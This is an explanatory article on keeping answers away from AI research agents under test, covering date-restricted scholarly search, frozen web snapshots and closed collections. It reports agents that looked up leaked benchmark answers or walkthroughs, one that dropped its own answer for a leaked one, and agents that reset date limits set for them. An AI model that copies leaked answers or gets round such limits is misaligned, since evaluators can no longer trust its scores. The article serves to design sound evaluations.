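# Frozen literature snapshots and date-restricted search for AI research agents

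## Why research agents need the literature, and how open search gives away the answer

A literature snapshot is the body of documents on a subject as it stood on a chosen date, kept unchanged. Evaluators build snapshots to test research agents, which are language models that work on a research task over many steps with tools such as search and code execution. Most of these tests use findings that have already been published, so an agent with an ordinary search engine can look up the answer. Removing search prevents this, but it also takes away a tool that every working researcher uses. Snapshots and search tools that return only documents dated before a cutoff are both attempts to avoid these two problems.

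Research agents already produce a lot of work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or field and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate they would need months to review. Open problems are therefore awkward tests, because nobody has an answer key and making one takes expert time or laboratory work. So most test makers use problems that people have already solved.

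### From a published paper to a test

A source paper is the published work that supplies both the problem and its answer. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes one of its tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, a study of how language models handle long inputs. The agent receives the question (how does a model's accuracy depend on where in the input the relevant information sits?), the kind of data to use and the measure to report. The testers withhold the experimental design and the published conclusion, which is that accuracy follows a U-shape, highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it sits in the middle. The agent has to design and run an experiment and report what it found.

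A language model then breaks the agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into individual claims and matches them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best of four agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100, mostly in runs from August 2025. An agent that opened *Lost in the Middle* could copy the U-shape without running the experiment.

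Other benchmarks withhold different information. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the earlier knowledge and the anomaly it left unexplained, but withholds the key claims and the conclusion. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) provides the paper with one results figure removed and allows internet access. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for a ranking of laboratory experiments by their measured outcome, for example 13 versions of a reaction that differ only in the added base. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) surveys such tests and finds that grading still relies on a predefined criterion of success, an expert's analysis or the source paper's findings. In nearly all of these cases, the withheld information is in a public document.

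### What an agent loses without search

The simplest way to keep an agent from that document is to switch off search, but the agent then loses access to the rest of the literature too. Researchers take definitions from the literature so that a quantity they measure means the same thing as in earlier work. They also take methods that others have shown to work, baselines, and some idea of what people have tried and dropped.

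Agents that do mathematics depend strictly on the literature. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, a system for writing research proofs, explain that an agent applying a published theorem to a new problem must show that the theorem's hypotheses hold there. An agent that remembers the theorem imperfectly cannot do this. An agent also cannot tell whether its result is new without access to earlier work. Gusev and Bernal Neira list judging novelty among their open questions, since agents cannot access part of the literature even in ordinary use.

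Fei and colleagues count retrieval and synthesis as one of six stages of research. Without search, an agent has to do that stage from what it remembers of its training data. The test then rewards memory, and a model trained later or on more papers gets an advantage that has little to do with research skill.

It is unclear how much today's agents gain from reading the literature. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared several setups for generating research ideas, and the only one without a literature search tool stayed closest to the papers it started from. With search, ideas moved further from those papers, but the overall pattern did not change. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents designed machine-learning methods with unrestricted internet access, but they searched for existing methods for their task in only 2 of 60 configurations. When the experimenters supplied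 reference papers and code, performance improved in 20 of 36 comparisons and fell in 15, and the agents opened only 5.4% of this material.

Access to papers helps little if an agent does not read them, so the case for leaving search on rests mainly on what the testers want to measure. A test can count skipping the literature as a bad choice only if the agent could have read it.

### What happens when search is open

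Evidence that search can reveal answers comes first from question benchmarks. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, an evaluation and data company, named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when an agent searching during a test finds clues to the answer that derive from the test set.

The researchers ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions across more than a hundred fields), SimpleQA (4,326 factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged any copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy that included the answers. The rate was about 3.4% for all three agents on Humanity's Last Exam, around 1% on SimpleQA,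 and from 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one logged case, the agent worked out an answer, then discarded it for the official one it found in a copy on Hugging Face.

The team blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, because higher accuracy on them might only mean they were easier. Accuracy on them dropped by about 15%. A drop of that size on 3% of a benchmark's questions lowers the overall score by roughly half a percentage point. That is small, but the gap between two leading models on Humanity's Last Exam was only 2.2% at the time.

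Blocking one site also couldn't show how much open search leaks answers overall. The detector flagged only web addresses that contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on blogs, in papers and on mirror sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

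Turning off search lowered scores far more than blocking Hugging Face did. The strongest of the three agents scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Some of that gain comes from legitimate research and some probably comes from leakage from other sites, but the experiment could not cleanly separate the two.

### Three grades of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tried to do better by grading what the agent sees. They worked with six medical benchmarks and used mainly Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect. Their grades, from mild to severe, are:

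- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include a link that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts such material. The agent has not opened it yet.
- Question-context leakage: a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the article behind it, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a retrieved page contains the question together with the correct answer.

Only explicit answers reliably helped the agent. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, its running answer was correct in 7.7% of cases just before it saw an explicit answer and in 89.7% just after. On questions with a metadata leak, the agent did better than on the rest in four benchmarks and worse in two, and question context alone gave no consistent gain. Counting suspicious links, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore a poor guide to how much a score has risen.

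The agent retrieved explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, but for only three of the 149 questions in a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

The largest inflation that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report, up to 4%, comes from that second set. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no flagged link (20.8%). This comparison assumes that the questions with and without flagged links are equally hard. Three explicit answers out of 149 could have added at most about two points, so 4% looks too high for this set.

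A high leak rate does not always produce a large gain in score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, because the underlying model had already learned nearly all of the material.

Valyu, an agent whose search draws on curated sources such as PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, leaked nothing on the same 100 MedQA questions. But it leaked on most questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts (78% in the main text, 65 of 100 in the appendix). A specialist scholarly tool therefore doesn't prevent leakage when the test comes from the collection it searches. This is the result most relevant to research tasks, because a task made from a published paper also comes from the literature the agent searches.

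### Contamination during the test and contamination of training data

Han and colleagues defined their term around material derived from the test set. A source paper is older than the test, so finding it falls slightly outside their definition, although the harm is the same. A broader term, solution contamination, fits better. It comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use it for cases where the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution to the task. The full write-up, which CAISI published in November 2025, sets the limit at what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. The source paper is past that limit, because a scientist starting a project cannot read the paper that will come out of it.

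CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, in which the model's training data included the benchmark. If testers choose a source paper published after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), the model should not be able to recall the paper, but it can still find it by searching. A perfect snapshot would keep the paper out of search results, but it would not stop the model from recalling a paper it was trained on.

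CAISI's examples come from its own test logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published walkthroughs or answers online in three instances and the older o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair old bugs in public software, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code. These cases make up only 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, though Hamin and Edelman treat both figures as lower bounds. The models that found answers online on Cybench were the newer and more capable ones. Agents can also find answers without the web, as CAISI's once did when they found a solution string left in a configuration file.

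There is less direct evidence from research tasks, and some of it is reassuring. Wang, Bai and colleagues worried that agents would look up the source paper, but they read through the logs and saw none do so. However, those were 2025 agents following instructions, and the team could not have blocked the papers inside commercial agents. Tu and colleagues, testing much newer models, accept that search can in principle find the answers to their public tasks. They keep the web open under rules, audit the search tools, require an agent to stop if it comes across the answer, and add 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. Runs in which agents saw identifiers of the source study showed no detectable advantage. This result supports the safeguards, but it is little evidence about agents running without them.

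Many tests have weaker protection. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, hides the target paper and supplies related literature. But its standard harness also offers live web search, scholarly search and page fetching, so an agent could still find the target paper online.

### Blocking the answer and keeping the research realistic

Testers therefore want to block the answer while keeping the research realistic, with access to the earlier work that a scientist on the same problem would have had. Switching off search mostly blocks the answer, but it also removes that earlier work. The live web can expose the answer, and it is unrealistic too, because it includes papers that nobody could have read when the project began. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a given source paper, allows limited search.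 Its agents can search only papers dated no later than the source paper, and they cannot access the source paper itself or the web.

Three methods are meant to supply this dated literature. A closed collection is a fixed set of papers or pages, such as the human-verified documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), and the agent can search nothing else. A scholarly search tool with a cutoff date returns only records from before that date. In tests by Miao and colleagues, for example, agents see the titles, abstracts and metadata of preprint versions released before each task's cutoff. A web snapshot replaces live web pages with copies stored on or before a given date.

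## Scholarly search tools with a cutoff date

A search tool with a cutoff date works on a live index of papers. A paper can have several versions with different dates, and its main result may be public in another form weeks earlier, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the agent may read each document.

### The admission rule

Miao and colleagues state such a rule exactly. Their benchmark, ResearchProofBench, asks agents to prove 51 results from 24 published papers in applied mathematics. For a task t, the agent may see only these documents:

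Allowed(t) = { d ∈ arXiv : public(d) < κ(p(t)) }

Here d is one version of a paper on arXiv, a public preprint server, and public(d) is that version's release date. The source paper of task t is p(t), and κ is its cutoff date, which applies to all tasks from that paper. The tool may return a version only if it was released strictly before the cutoff.

Testers set the cutoff at the earliest date they know the answer was public, or earlier if they want a margin. If they miss an earlier appearance, such as a talk or preprint, the cutoff will be too late.

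When the testers know the day the answer came out but not the time, they set the cutoff at midnight UTC at the start of that day, which excludes the whole day. The agent loses at most one day of papers, and nobody has to work out whether another paper from that day came out before or after the answer.

Authors can revise a preprint, and arXiv keeps the old versions. For each paper, the tool returns the latest version from before the cutoff, because a researcher at the time would have read that one. *RINI* (2026), which uses a fixed set of arXiv papers, also records the exact paper version along with the date restriction for each test case.

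Later revisions of the source paper do not move the cutoff, even if the testers grade against a corrected version from a year later. The first version already made the answer public, and with a cutoff at the date of the correction, the tool could return that version.

The rule also excludes a lot of harmless literature. Only arXiv versions with verified release dates qualify, so the agent can't see books, blog posts or papers that appeared only in journals, however old they are. It also gets abstracts without full text, which is a real limitation for proofs because an abstract rarely lists every condition of a theorem. PACE still scored higher with these abstracts than with no search.

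### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a team finds that fine-tuning a coding model on a few hundred examples of admitted mistakes makes it half as likely to hide a failed test. A tester wants to know whether an agent can rediscover this result.

The team opened a code repository on 3 March 2026 with the result on its front page. A forum post followed on 10 March and the arXiv paper on 24 March. In May the team posted a second version with more models, and the tester grades against that version. The April revision of a related paper on hidden test failures cites the new result in its abstract.

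The answer first became public on 3 March, so the cutoff is midnight UTC at the start of that day.

| Document | Release date | Served? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related paper, version 1 | 12 November 2025 | No | Early enough, but version 2 replaces it |
| Related paper, version 2 | 20 February 2026 | Yes | Latest version before the cutoff |
| Another team's paper on code review | 3 March 2026, morning | No | The whole day is out |
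| Code repository | 3 March 2026, afternoon | No | Sets the cutoff; not on arXiv in any case |
| Forum post | 10 March 2026 | No | Too late; not on arXiv |
| A third team's paper, which discusses the forum post | 12 March 2026 | No | Too late |
| Source paper, version 1 | 24 March 2026 | No | Too late |
| Related paper, version 3 | 14 April 2026 | No | Too late; its abstract gives the answer |
| Source paper, version 2 | 20 May 2026 | No | Too late; does not move the cutoff |

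Small changes to the cutoff rule would leak the answer. The agent could read the third team's paper, which discusses the forum post, if the cutoff were the arXiv date of 24 March, and it could read the source paper if the cutoff were the May date.

A third mistake, which is easier to make, is to date each paper by its first version but return the current text. The related paper is then treated as a document from November 2025, but the agent reads the April abstract, which contains the answer. Any index that keeps a single record per paper carries this risk. The tool reference of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, lists one publication date for each paper and no field for versions.

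### Keeping the date out of the agent's reach

*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines a date-controlled tool as one with an adjustable latest date. Ordinary web search is the special case in which that date is today. An agent that can set its own cutoff may set it later than intended, a problem Xian, Cui and colleagues ran into in an early study.

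Their agents filled in missing words in the abstracts of well-known scientific breakthroughs, with half or three quarters of the words masked. The agents could use Google search, and the researchers set its latest date to points before and after the paper's publication. (How well Google's own date limits work is a separate problem.)

The search date mattered less for stronger models. The agent's text was scored on its similarity to the real abstract, with identical texts scoring 1. In the higher-scoring of two sets of runs, changing the date shifted the score by 0.09 to 0.12 with GPT-3.5, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 with GPT-4o. The stronger models had probably learned much of this material in training. For an abstract about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, the agent found nothing useful when its search was limited to before 2008. It reasoned that the work was not yet known, but completed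 the text from memory anyway.

According to the appendix, the agents tended to reset the date parameter, and the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it. That was enough for a text-completion study with older models, but a test with a hidden answer needs a date limit that the agent cannot change.

Miao and colleagues do not let the agent set the cutoff date. The agent searches the index through a gateway program, which offers a single search function that takes only the query and the number of results. The host machine ties a private token to each task, and the token fixes the source paper and the cutoff, so no query can change them.

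The gateway runs outside the agent's workspace. The protocol also requires the testers to close the other routes, including web browsing, downloads and model providers' built-in search tools. If they can't enforce one of these conditions, they have to mark it as unavailable.

### Checking every date twice

The gateway passes the query to an index, whose dates may be wrong. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), a test of 25 biomedical data analyses, addresses this by using the earliest date the team could find for each source paper on preprint servers, on journal websites or in print. This check removed 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. The source papers all appeared between July and September 2026, after the latest training cutoff of the eight models tested.

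In one task, the agent has to find out whether blood magnesium levels are associated with depression in NHANES, a US health survey. It gets the question but no data, so it must download the survey files, analyse them and report an estimate. It also needs earlier papers to find the usual definitions and adjustments.

When the agent searches for papers, the tool adds the cutoff date to the query it sends to PubMed or another index, which should then return only earlier records. The tool then checks the date of each returned record and drops any dated on or after the cutoff.

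The second check is there because the index's dates are unreliable. When a 2026 record has no month or day, the index may date it 1 January 2026, so a paper from September would pass a July cutoff. Ai2's tool reference describes the same convention, in which the filter treats a paper whose exact date is unknown as published on 1 January of its publication year. Because this error only makes papers look older, it cannot exclude a paper published before the cutoff.

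The second check catches papers that an index let through by applying its filter loosely, but it misses placeholder dates because it reads the same wrong date again. A tool could reject every record dated 1 January, which would also exclude some legitimate papers, or look the paper up elsewhere. Li and colleagues do not say what their tool does with such a record during a run, but they treated 1 January as a placeholder when they chose their source papers. After each run, they also look up every identifier the agent came across, including those of papers it cited from memory, in the databases Europe PMC and Crossref.

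Miao and colleagues avoid the problem of placeholder dates by including only papers with verified dates. Another solution is to set the cutoff at 1 January and include only papers dated before it. This excludes every paper with a placeholder date in that year, but the agent would lose up to a year of literature.

### The Asta tools and lists of citing papers

Ai2 runs a much larger tool of this kind, the Asta Scientific Corpus. It covers more than 225 million papers, with the full text of about 12 million indexed for passage search. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) uses it in a suite of 11 scientific benchmarks.

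The cutoffs in AstaBench are meant to give agents tested months apart the same literature, not to hide the source paper. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), the announcement of the suite, explains that new discoveries can change the right answer to a question. Each cutoff is therefore the date on which the benchmark was ready, with that day excluded. The cutoff is 1 June 2025 for PaperFindingBench, where agents search for papers that match a description, and 17 October 2024 for LitQA2, a set of biology questions. An agent answering a LitQA2 question is supposed to find the paper that contains the answer.

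Only four of AstaBench's 11 benchmarks use a date cutoff, and a fifth limits the agent to a list of papers. The other six, including the two in which an agent carries out a whole research project, provide a code tool but no literature search. AstaBench therefore shows that date-filtered search works at scale, but does not include it in the tasks where a leaked source paper would do the most damage.

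In the Asta tools, keyword search filters by publication date, and passage search filters by the date a paper entered the index. With a cutoff of 1 June 2025, a paper published on 20 May but indexed on 10 June can appear in keyword search but not in passage search. A November 2025 paper with no exact date is left out of passage search but gets through keyword search, which treats it as published on 1 January 2025.

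The index date looks like the safer of the two because it does not depend on a publisher's metadata, but filtering by it permanently hides papers that researchers could already read on a preprint server but that had not been indexed by the cutoff date. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, found that every index tested lags on recent preprints.

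The most serious known fault is a gap in AstaBench's date filter. The tool that lists the papers citing a given paper also returns papers published after the cutoff date. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes a system that writes and improves search agents for PaperFindingBench, and the system's documentation for those agents notes the gap. It looks easy to fix, since Ai2's reference shows that the tool accepts a date range. An ordinary paper record can also include citations, so a tester would have to check there as well.

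The gap does little harm in PaperFindingBench, because the scorer penalizes agents for returning papers from after the cutoff. In a rediscovery test, however, the gap could reveal the answer in one step. The source paper appears in the list of citing papers for every item in its bibliography, so an agent only has to find one of those items and look up the papers that cite it.

Good search agents do this routinely. Borthwick's best one follows citations in both directions from the papers that fit the query. In an earlier project, the same system found such a gap while working on a forecasting task. An interface revealed future data points, and the developers had to fix it.

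Li and colleagues remove links to citing papers. PaperFindingBench could not do that, because some of its queries are for papers that cite a particular work. A search tool for such a benchmark has to keep the links and filter them by date.

These cutoffs do not restrict an agent that uses other tools. The public interface to Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, does not apply AstaBench's cutoff, so Borthwick had to forbid the agents to call it. When AstaBench came out, more than half of the 22 types of agent it compared, including the research products of OpenAI, Perplexity and Elicit, used their own tools. Ai2 labels such entries on its leaderboard, but the labels do not limit what the agents can read.

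### Blocklists and date rules

BioStudyBench adds a blocklist to the date filter. For each task, the blocklist contains the source paper's DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign), its two PubMed identifiers and its URLs on the publisher's site. If the source paper passes the date filter because its date is wrong, the blocklist should still exclude it.

Li and colleagues took the idea from *PaperBench* (2025), a test by Starace and colleagues in which agents try to replicate AI papers. PaperBench has no date limit, so agents may browse the current web, except for a list of prohibited code repositories for each paper. This suits a replication test reasonably well, because the agent already has the paper and must only be kept from finding the original code, which is usually at a known address.

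A blocklist alone is much weaker when the tester needs to hide a finding, because other documents may repeat it. In the invented example, a careful tester could block the source paper, the repository and the forum post, but the agent could still read the answer in the third team's paper or in the related paper's April abstract. The tester would have to find every such document before the test and keep looking as new ones appeared. Han and colleagues had the same difficulty when they blocked Hugging Face but copies on other sites remained accessible.

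A date rule removes all of these documents, even those nobody knows about. It also removes later papers unrelated to the answer, and it fails when a date is wrong. A blocklist does not depend on dates, so it makes sense to use both. The blocklist can be short because it only has to cover the source paper and its direct copies.

### Logs, replay and failed searches

Miao and colleagues' gateway stores every response. If the agent repeats a query, the gateway returns the stored result, even if the index has since changed. In replay-only mode, it makes no network requests and rejects any query whose response it has not stored. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can edit the record later without detection.

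These records let a reviewer see exactly what the agent read, but they do not make two agents' searches fully comparable. A second agent will word its queries differently, and the index may rank papers differently by then. In the protocol that Miao and colleagues call "frozen", only the admission rule and the stored responses are fixed, while the index continues to change.

When a search fails, PACE's protocol forbids the gateway from falling back on the live web or the current version of a paper. That fallback would help an ordinary user, but in a test it could show the agent material from after the cutoff, exactly where the dated literature is thin. The agent instead gets an empty result, much as a researcher might have before the finding was published.

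An outage is different because it keeps the agent from finding papers that did exist. Slow tools can do similar damage. One of Borthwick's agents lost 21 points to timeouts after repeated slow calls to the Asta tools. A tester who forbids the fallback should therefore use the log to distinguish searches that failed from searches that found nothing.

### Checking dates and checking content

Li and colleagues audited their tools and report that none of the 8,071 records returned over 17,429 tool calls had a date after the cutoff. The true rate of post-cutoff records would be below about 0.04% with 95% confidence if the records were independent, but they aren't, because agents working on the same task tend to find the same papers.

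It is also unclear which dates the count relies on. The tools drop records with late dates before the agent sees them, so a count based on the dates used for filtering would be zero even if some of those dates were wrong. A count based on the later check in Europe PMC and Crossref would be stronger evidence. Li and colleagues report the count with their search controls and describe the later check separately.

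Even if every date were correct, the audit could not show that the answer was absent. In the invented example, the tool serves the February version of the related paper. If that version mentioned the other team's result as a private communication, the agent would read the answer in a correctly dated paper.

In biomedical research, an agent may find the answer by more ordinary routes. An agency that runs a survey often publishes its own tables, and these may contain the figure that a later paper reports. Li and colleagues' instructions for choosing tasks flag numbers that had already appeared in such official reports, because a model might remember them. An agent could also find them. It can download files directly from approved government servers, where the filter on the literature tools does not apply. The team acknowledges that date filters and restricted hosts do not guarantee that every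 source is free of the answer.

The scores also don't show how much reading the literature helped, because the comparison adds the data and the literature at the same time. The eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without data or tools, and between 56% and 95% with both, an average gain of 47 percentage points. Most of that gain probably comes from analysing the data.

A model can answer correctly without leakage, because many findings are easy to guess. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 papers published after its training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null.

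Checking content requires someone to read what the tool returned, which Miao and colleagues include in their review. For each proof, they record whether the retrieved text supplied a definition, a usable theorem, an idea that still needed work, or the requested answer itself. They also identify the passage and what the agent added to it. The reading is manageable because their agents see only abstracts. With full papers, a reviewer would have to search far more text for a single sentence that gives the result away.

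## Closed collections of papers and web pages

A closed collection, unlike a live index with a cutoff date, stays the same from run to run, so two agents tested months apart search the same text. But the testers have to decide in advance which documents an agent might need.

Testers build most closed collections in roughly the same way. They choose questions and gather the documents that support each answer. They add distractors, which are unrelated or misleading documents, so that the agent has to search for the right ones. Then they index the whole set and give the agent a tool that searches only that index.

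### Building BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* documents each of these steps. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. An agent has to combine information from several pages to be sure of the answer.

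BrowseComp contains only questions and answers, so the team had to find the supporting web pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search for pages that support each clue, which is much easier than finding the answer. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that supports each clue and judged whether the pages together answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

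The team dropped about a third of the questions. The model returned no usable evidence for 124, the team could not download a needed page for another 137, and the human check left 830 of the remaining 1,005. The team also excluded 42 questions that depend on distances in Google Maps and 13 that have more than one valid answer. A closed collection therefore affects which questions a test can include, favouring those whose evidence is in ordinary pages of text.

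To find distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and sent these to Google. The resulting pages are called hard negatives because they match part of a question without answering it. The finished collection has 100,195 pages. On average, a question has 76 hard negatives and 6.1 evidence pages, 2.9 of which contain the final answer.

The evidence pages contain enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of them when given these pages directly, and human checkers confirmed that the rest were answerable too. It is less certain that the distractors are irrelevant. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reused the questions for a different study but left out the distractors because nobody could verify that they contribute nothing to an answer.

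### One agent, several search engines

The team tested the agents with several search engines. BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the model can match a page to a query even if they share few words.

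GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without search, 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The last two runs used the same model, pages and instructions, so the 14-point gain comes from the search engine alone. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Anthropic's Opus 4 improved even more with the same switch, from 15.5% to 36.1%.

Differences this large can reverse a comparison between models. o3 with the better engine scored 63.5%, beating GPT-5 with BM25, but GPT-5 did better whenever both used the same engine. Giving every model the same engine doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ranking can still depend on which engine is chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.5 points with BM25, but lost to it by 4.3 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Since scores depend on both the agent and the search engine, testers should report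 both and ideally try more than one engine.

The amount of text the agent sees also affects its score. In the main runs, each search returned five pages, cut to their first 512 tokens (a few hundred words). For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any answer page. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole pages, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

With Google's live search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, about ten points below its best result on the closed collection. The closed collection may be easier than the web, but the two tests used both different pages and different search engines, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

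### Where the leaderboard stands

As of April 2026, the highest score on Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* was 80.0%, from the small model GPT-5-mini with the search system openJiuwen. GPT-5 with the commercial search engine Mixedbread came second with 78.4%. Tevatron's published results include four GPT-5 runs on the same pages: 57.6% with BM25, 71.7% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 74.1% with Mixedbread, and 78.4% when another team, Agentica, used Mixedbread and made about twice as many searches.

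These figures differ slightly from the team's original ones because a different model grades the answers. GPT-4.1 was the first judge, but the organisers worried that OpenAI might withdraw it and now give priority to Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. Changing the judge alone raised GPT-5's score from 70.1% to 71.7%. Scores on a fixed collection are therefore fully comparable over time only if the judge is fixed too.

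Newer work reports scores well above those on the leaderboard. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.9% with GPT-5.4 in November 2026. It compared three harnesses, the programs that run an agent's searches and decide how much of the results it sees. With the same model and index, the other two harnesses scored 84.7% and 91.5%. The paper's own harness, which scored highest, also reranks the results and returns short snippets instead of long passages. Scores this high leave little room for the benchmark to separate the strongest agents.

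### Larger collections

BrowseComp-Plus contains 100,000 pages, but on average only about 82 of them belong to a given question. Most of the rest concern other questions, and a good search engine can easily skip them, so the search is easier than the collection's size suggests.

The team tested the effect of collection size by adding pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, until the collection had 9.8 million pages. The top 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B then contained 37.6% of the evidence pages, down from 47.7%, and the accuracy of an agent built on Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. BM25 improved a little, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of which words are rare.

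Since the order of the engines and agents did not change, the team concluded that 100,000 pages are enough. This is weak evidence for today's agents, because the agents in this check answered only about one question in ten, and general educational pages are much weaker distractors than pages chosen to resemble the answer. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses the same technique to make a version with a million pages. The technique does isolate the effect of size, because the questions and their evidence stay the same.

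Another approach uses a collection that was built independently of the questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a search service over a fixed, web-scale index. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. They took questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks and searched ClimbMix for evidence for every step of the reasoning.

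The team kept only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and had to edit more than half of those. Even a collection of 553 million documents can lack a birth month or an old statistic that a question depends on. The team searched with BM25, so it may have missed some evidence that was in the collection. Either way, a large independent collection is more realistic, but it supports far fewer of the questions.

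Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on three collections, including an earlier ClimbMix release with 57 questions. The table gives the results with their own harness. A document counts as relevant if the makers of its collection labelled it as supporting an answer.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Relevant documents per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 6.1 | 94.9% |
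| Wikipedia, copy of November 2023 | 6.1 million | 232 | 1.7 | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix | 553 million | 57 | about 117 | 68.4% |

Wikipedia and ClimbMix were both much harder than BrowseComp-Plus, but Wikipedia was harder than ClimbMix even though ClimbMix is larger. This may be because ClimbMix repeats the same facts in many places, so an agent that misses one page can find another, while Wikipedia often has only one relevant page. The three sets of questions also differ, so the table can't separate the effects of collection size, repetition and question difficulty.

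### Collections of scientific papers

Collections of papers vary just as much. *SAGE*, a test of literature search, uses a collection of up to 50,000 papers per field, built around the papers that agents have to find. *ForeSci* gives the agent a separate knowledge base for each question. A small collection of this kind takes little effort to search and check, but it makes the right paper easier to find, and the choice of documents may itself be a clue.

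*ScholarCatalyst* uses a single collection for all its questions, made up of the titles and abstracts of 190,896 papers, nearly all in computer science. About 181,000 are arXiv papers from 2020 to 2024, and the rest are works cited by the test's 207 source papers. The researchers who led the projects behind those source papers marked which earlier papers had helped them or could have helped.

The same researchers also supplied the distractors by rejecting papers that were on the topic but offered them no useful idea. The rejected papers are at least as similar to the research question as the helpful ones, by two measures. Ranking by similarity therefore does little to separate the two groups. The best search engine placed 48% of the helpful papers in its top 20, and an agent that used a similar engine as a tool reached 42%.

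The search tool affects results here too. GPT-4.1 came across 46% of the helpful papers when it searched by meaning, but only 8% when it searched the text for exact patterns. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 did about equally well with either tool, though it may have learned about many of the source papers in training.

The date rule admits papers up to and including the source paper's own date. It typically removes only about 320 papers, leaving a median of 190,574, because most of the collection ends in 2024, before any of the source papers appeared. The collection has very little literature from 2025 onwards, apart from papers that the source papers cite.

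The team describes searching this collection as an easier version of what researchers do, since arXiv alone has more than three million papers. Giving an agent web search in addition to the closed collection changed the share of helpful papers in its top 20 by at most one percentage point, even though the source paper appeared in the web results for 85 of 203 questions.

This is less reassuring than it looks because the web tool cut every page to 6,000 characters, so the agent would rarely have reached a paper's reference list. When the team supplied that list directly, the agent's score on the projects' central questions rose from 39% to 74%. The test was open to a leak, and the agent probably just failed to reach the useful part of the leaked text.

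*RINI* uses its fixed set of papers to study whether agents credit earlier work. The team generated research proposals in pairs, giving the model a paper that had already established the central idea for one proposal and a paper on the same topic that had not for the other. Because the team supplied the paper, a failure to credit it could not result from failing to find it.

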